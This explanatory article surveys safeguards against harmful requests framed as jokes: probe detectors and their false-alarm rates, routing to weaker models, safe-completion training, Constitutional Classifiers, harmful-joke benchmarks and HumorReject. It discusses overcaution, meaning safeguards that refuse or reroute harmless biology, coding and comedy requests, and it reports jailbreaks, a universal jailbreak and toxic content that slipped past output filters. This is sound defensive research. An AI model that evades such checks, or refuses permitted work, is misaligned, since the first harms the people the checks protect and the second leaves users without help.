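No internal detector had an average catch rate above 41.6% at the 1% setting. Averages also hid some near-total failures. One detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% setting. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11.4% of that family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless messages, and all of it when it flagged 7.6%. Almost every score in the family lay in a narrow band just below the threshold.

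A developer could try to fix the detector by giving it examples of what it missed. The detector compares each message with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful examples with ones resembling a family of messages it had missed. On Llama 3, its catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the catch rate for the targeted family didn't improve, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding joking requests to such a detector's examples could have similar side effects, so a developer would need to retest it on everything else.

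None of the twelve families was based on humour, and the attacks were not designed to fool these detectors. An attacker who knew about the detector would probably evade it more often. Newer models might give detectors clearer signals, but that would need testing at a realistic threshold too.

### When harmful messages are rare

Even a good detector makes mostly false accusations if harmful messages are rare. Let *b* be the share of messages that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful messages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

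$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}$$

If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 messages include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so about 8% of the messages it flags would be harmful.

| Detector | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right |
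|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Disguise cuts the catch rate to 50% | 50 | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 probe, strict real-user threshold | 42 | 58 | 400 | 9.4% |
| Llama 3 probe, Dolly threshold | 88 | 12 | 12,388 | 0.7% |

If disguise cuts the catch rate to 50%, the share of correct flags falls to about 5%. The number of missed harmful messages rises fivefold, but the total number of flags falls by less than 4%, from 1,089 to 1,049, so an operator who watched only the flags might not notice the change.

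The last two rows apply the linear probe's results to the same imaginary traffic. At the strict setting, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of real messages, better than the 1% it was set for, although the 0.4% comes from just two flags among 500 messages. The threshold based on Dolly catches twice as many harmful messages but produces more than 12,000 false alarms.

The proportions would be different for a service where misuse is common, or for a detector that looks only for a risky subject. They could easily be worse for joking requests. People often joke with chatbots, and if harmless jokes with alarming words greatly outnumber harmful requests framed as jokes, a detector that reacts to a joking tone combined with alarming words will mostly flag harmless jokes.

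### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When most flags are wrong, refusing every flagged request mostly annoys innocent users. A developer can instead have a less capable model answer those requests. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company said that Fable would not answer requests in certain high-risk areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, and that in most cases the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer them.

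Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current system, in which classifiers check every request, along with files, search results and anything else the model reads. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, and those about many topics in biology and some kinds of AI development go to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Neither Fable nor Opus answers attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse the requests passed to it.

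Routing flagged requests to a weaker model suits dangers that come from the stronger model's extra ability. If Fable could help with a cyberattack that Opus could not, having Opus answer removes much of the danger, and a student whose request was wrongly flagged still gets help. The developer can therefore set a threshold that flags more harmless requests than would be tolerable if every flag led to a refusal. Routing does little about requests that the weaker model could fulfil equally well, such as writing a threatening letter.

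False alarms are still a problem. Anthropic calls the safeguards intentionally broad and wants them to produce fewer false positives. It advises against using Fable for professional biology research. To deter coordinated attacks, it also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer, but only in categories where false positives are least common. Those categories do not include offensive hacking.

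Routing also makes independent testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anyone who repeats the joking experiment on a system like this will need to record which model answered each request. Otherwise, they won't be able to tell whether a low ASR came from the classifier, Fable or Opus.

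## Checking the answer, including answers that are jokes

A joking tone doesn't make an answer less dangerous, so a system can judge the answer instead of guessing the asker's motive. Besides answering in full or refusing, it can leave out the dangerous details and help with the rest.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of the older method with two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but one sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, refused the suspicious version and answered the other in full.

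In *safe-completion* training, a model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general information without practical detail when a subject is restricted, and refuses when it can't safely help at all, with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good reward if it points the user to something useful.

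Multiplying the two scores also means that a more helpful answer can outscore a safer one. A perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.5 scores 0.5, while a borderline answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6 scores 0.54, so the training would favour the borderline answer. This might help to explain why the new method did slightly worse than refusal training on openly malicious requests about illegal activity in a controlled comparison, although Yuan and colleagues didn't test the cause. They think the extra failures were probably minor.

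That comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. A second comparison, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, is closer to what users experienced, but those models differ in many other ways. People reviewed answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
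| | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety. Automated graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 requests. They rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers to biology questions were also less severe, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

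Safe-completion training still takes some account of intent. If a user clearly says they want to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that it would otherwise allow. So a model still has to interpret jokes. For example, a user might threaten to blow up the office if the printer jams again, then ask how printers work. Almost nobody would take that threat seriously.

### Constitutional Classifiers

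Anthropic checks answers with separate classifiers around the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules for what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Language models used the rules to write example requests and answers, which the researchers translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreaks to make training data for the classifiers.

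One classifier screens the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. If an answer opened with a joke and moved on to real instructions, the system would ideally stop it before the user saw any of the instructions.

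Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused a large number of harmless requests.

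A later, more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. However, participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak in the first-generation system, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

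### Reading the question with the answer

Some answers are harmful only in light of the question. "Two spoonfuls in the watering can every evening" sounds like plant care, unless someone has just asked how to kill a colleague's fern with salt. A classifier given only the answer can't distinguish the two cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited this weakness and replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation.

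This worked better but took 50% more compute, so the final system adds a first stage that needs less compute. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving them nearly equal weight.

Training the probe involved a difficulty that affects any check on an unfinished answer. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the prediction at each token *t* the weight

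$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

where *z* is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the training doesn't push the probe to see harm in an innocent opening. A confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

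Paid testers attacked four systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
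| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security ranking is based on very few successful attacks. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first-generation rate, they would have found about four. If successes were independent, testers would still find one or none by chance about one time in nine at that rate. The rounds of testing also differed in their questions and rewards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system, although experts working outside the bounty programme had used automated tools and a lot of effort to find some in the two-classifier system.

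### What harmless users lose

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38% in the first paper as the baseline. In the later comparison, the first-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the other systems in that comparison refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, so it may include a few requests that the classifiers were right to flag.

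Even so, 0.05% is only 500 requests in a million. The effect is much more noticeable for people who work in the subjects the classifiers cover. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 at first passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85%. People can now ask Fable about symptoms and lab results much more freely, but it still passes questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

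Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to make sure it catches the dangerous ones. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging requests more often.

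None of these tests used joking requests. An output classifier may be less affected by a joking request than a request filter is, but it would need testing on comic answers. The models in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment tended to answer jokes with jokes, and Pinneri and Louizos found that a change of style can alter a guard model's verdict on an answer.

### When the joke is the harm

Yuan's and Sharma's teams mainly ask whether an answer would help someone do harm. A demeaning joke may not help anyone do anything, but it may still hurt or degrade the people it is about. In that case, the wording and tone are part of the harm, and removing them may also remove the joke.

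Language models have some tendency to write stereotyped or toxic jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models write punchlines for 10,000 neutral joke openings from Reddit. Punchlines with more stereotyping and toxicity received higher automatic humour scores, by up to 7% on average and up to 20% for individual models. Asking the models to imitate famous comedians generally made the jokes more toxic.

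The humour score came from a model trained on Reddit votes, so it partly measures what Reddit users like. Because the openings came from jokes that relied on stereotypes, the results are a poor guide to how often models write offensive jokes in general. Toxicity was also difficult to measure, as a specialised classifier labelled 71% of the punchlines toxic and a language model only 35%.

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, tested whether models could recognise existing harmful jokes. They collected 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 images and 1,200 videos, mostly in English and Arabic. Seven people labelled each item as safe, overtly harmful or covertly harmful, and the majority decided. Overt harm includes slurs and graphic images, while covert harm depends on implication or cultural knowledge.

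The published results for written jokes give accuracy and the share of harmful jokes caught, but not the false-positive rate, which can be calculated from the other figures. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic and English, labelled about 558 of the 1,000 Arabic jokes correctly. About 429 of those were harmful, so it passed only about 129 of the 546 safe jokes and flagged the other 417 or so as harmful.

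| Model | Language | Covert harm caught | Overt harm caught | Safe jokes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | English | 87.9% | 90.4% | 8% |
| | Arabic | 71.9% | 85.6% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 76.4% | 69.4% | 4% |
| | Arabic | 62.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 65.3% | 57.3% | 1% |
| | Arabic | 47.8% | 69.4% | 0% |
| ALLaM 7B | English | 88.0% | 98.6% | 44% |
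| | Arabic | 92.0% | 98.3% | 76% |

ALLaM caught the most harmful jokes in the table, but it flagged too many safe ones to be a good filter for a comedy website. Sharshar and colleagues treat Gemini 3 Pro as a step back from Gemini 2.5 Pro because it missed more harmful jokes, but it also flagged hardly any safe ones. It may understand jokes just as well and have a higher threshold for calling them harmful.

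GPT-5.2 detected covert harm almost as often as overt harm in English text. The gap was wider in Arabic, and much wider in English images, where the model detected 88.5% of overt harm and 49.7% of covert harm. A picture and its caption can each be harmless alone, so a model has to interpret them together.

The labels are debatable. Sharshar and colleagues first define a harmful joke as one that uses a sensitive theme to demean or target someone. Their instructions to annotators are broader, covering any joke with sexual, violent, religious or similar themes "capable of causing discomfort". A gentle joke about a funeral could be safe under the first definition and harmful under the second. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore reflect reasonable differences over what counts as harmful.

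### Comedians and AI agents

Where that line falls affects comedians who use AI. For *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 stand-up performers from one comedy community. About 71% used AI to polish or review their scripts, and 47% used it to find ideas. Among those who used AI, 31.4% had encountered safety refusals (25.7% occasionally and 5.7% often).

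Those percentages fit a group of 35 users, of whom 11 would have met refusals and two would have met them often. The survey doesn't show what material the models refused, so we can't tell how many of the refusals were mistakes. Performers who had met refusals were more inclined to increase their use of AI in future. Cui and colleagues suggest that comedians may have trouble recognising risky material, but a simpler explanation is that people who use AI a lot meet more refusals and also like it more.

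Cui and colleagues also examined more than 30,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Humorous posts were more likely to be unsafe than serious ones, especially in the categories "edgy" and "manipulative". Part of the link may come from how the categories are defined, since edgy posts are often jokes. The finding also doesn't show that the agents used humour to hide anything.

The same researchers built HumorSafe, a test in which models write jokes or make plain text funny. When five recent models continued existing jokes, 3% to 10% of the results were mildly toxic and less than 1% were severely toxic. These rates are far below those in Dogra and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used different models, joke openings and judges.

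### Refusing with a joke

A model can also use humour to avoid helping. Wu and colleagues developed HumorReject, a method that trains a model to answer harmful requests with harmless nonsense. For example, if a user asks how to ruin a colleague's fern, the model might suggest reading it the minutes of the last budget meeting.

They expected this to help because ordinary refusals depend heavily on their first few words. If an attacker makes the answer begin with agreement, a refusal no longer fits, and the model's training to write coherent text pushes it towards complying. A joke can follow almost any opening, so the model can stay coherent without helping.

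The training set was small. For 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, the model learned to prefer a joke written by GPT-4o over a harmful answer. For 200 ordinary requests, it learned to prefer a normal answer over a joke, so that it wouldn't turn into a clown whenever someone wanted a recipe. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused outright | 96% | 2% |
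| Harmful requests answered with humour | 0% | 95% |
| Answers judged safe, plain harmful requests | 97% | 100% |
| Answers judged safe, attacks on the answer's opening | 63.2% | 98.8% |
| Answers judged safe, disguised requests | 41.0% | 84.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 95.2% | 94.8% |

Wu and colleagues had predicted the large gain against attacks on the opening. They also used the same method to train a model to refuse directly, and it resisted these attacks less well, which suggests that the humour itself contributed. However, half of the 100 test requests came from AdvBench, which is so repetitive that some of them probably resembled the training requests. Another defence, Circuit Breaker, did slightly better on the disguised requests and on XSTest without using humour.

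Whether a joke is a good refusal also depends on who receives it. Someone with an innocent question may not realise that the model has declined, and gets no explanation or alternative. For someone asking about self-harm, a joke could be much worse than a plain refusal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that humour can trivialise serious concerns and may not suit every culture.

### A later test of HumorReject

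Cui and colleagues tried HumorReject on six newer models, with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench:

| Model | Refused, without → with HumorReject | Judged safe, without → with HumorReject |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.0% → 5.3% | 79.7% → 90.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 76.0% → 4.3% | 85.0% → 99.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.7% → 9.7% | 92.0% → 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.7% → 82.3% | 98.3% → 99.3% |
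| GPT-5 mini | 92.7% → 46.7% | 98.3% → 96.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.4% → 31.0% | 98.8% → 100% |
| *Average* | 86.7% → 29.9% | 91.8% → 96.9% |

On average, the models refused far less often but gave safe answers more often, so counting refusals would have wrongly suggested that they had become less safe. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek and Doubao, which had the most room to improve. GPT-5 mini became slightly less safe.

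It isn't clear how Cui and colleagues applied the method to models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, whose weights are not public. They may have used written instructions instead of training. Wu and colleagues found that instructions alone gave weaker protection, because some models followed them poorly and users could avoid them. That could explain why GPT-5.6 Luna still refused most requests outright.

The jokes by themselves did not make the answers noticeably more toxic. Mild toxicity appeared in 1.5% of answers without HumorReject and 1.3% with it, although subtle stereotypes rose from 0.7% to 1.4%. But Cui and colleagues showed that an attacker could get toxic content into the humorous refusals while the answers still appeared safe.

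The researchers then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as output filters, and both consistently passed answers that mixed toxic jokes with refusals. The researchers give no error rate, and the one answer they print is a weak example of failure. It responds to a request about getting a bomb through airport security with absurd jokes about rubber chickens and whoopee cushions. Both filters classified it as safe because it contained no usable information, which is true. Many people would find the joke tasteless, but it doesn't demean anyone.

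The filters' explanations focus on whether the answer helps with the harmful request, and HumorReject's own safety judge used much the same standard. This leaves a gap, because a racist joke could pass if it gave no practical help and didn't endorse what the user had asked for. To catch it, a filter would also have to check whether the joke itself is harmful, and the results from *Harm or Humor* suggest that models' judgments on that would often differ from people's.

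Cui and colleagues tried to fix the problem by showing three of the models labelled examples of safe and harmful humour and telling them to stay funny and safe. Toxicity and stereotyping fell only slightly. Refusals rose considerably and the answers became much less funny, which undid much of what HumorReject was meant to achieve.
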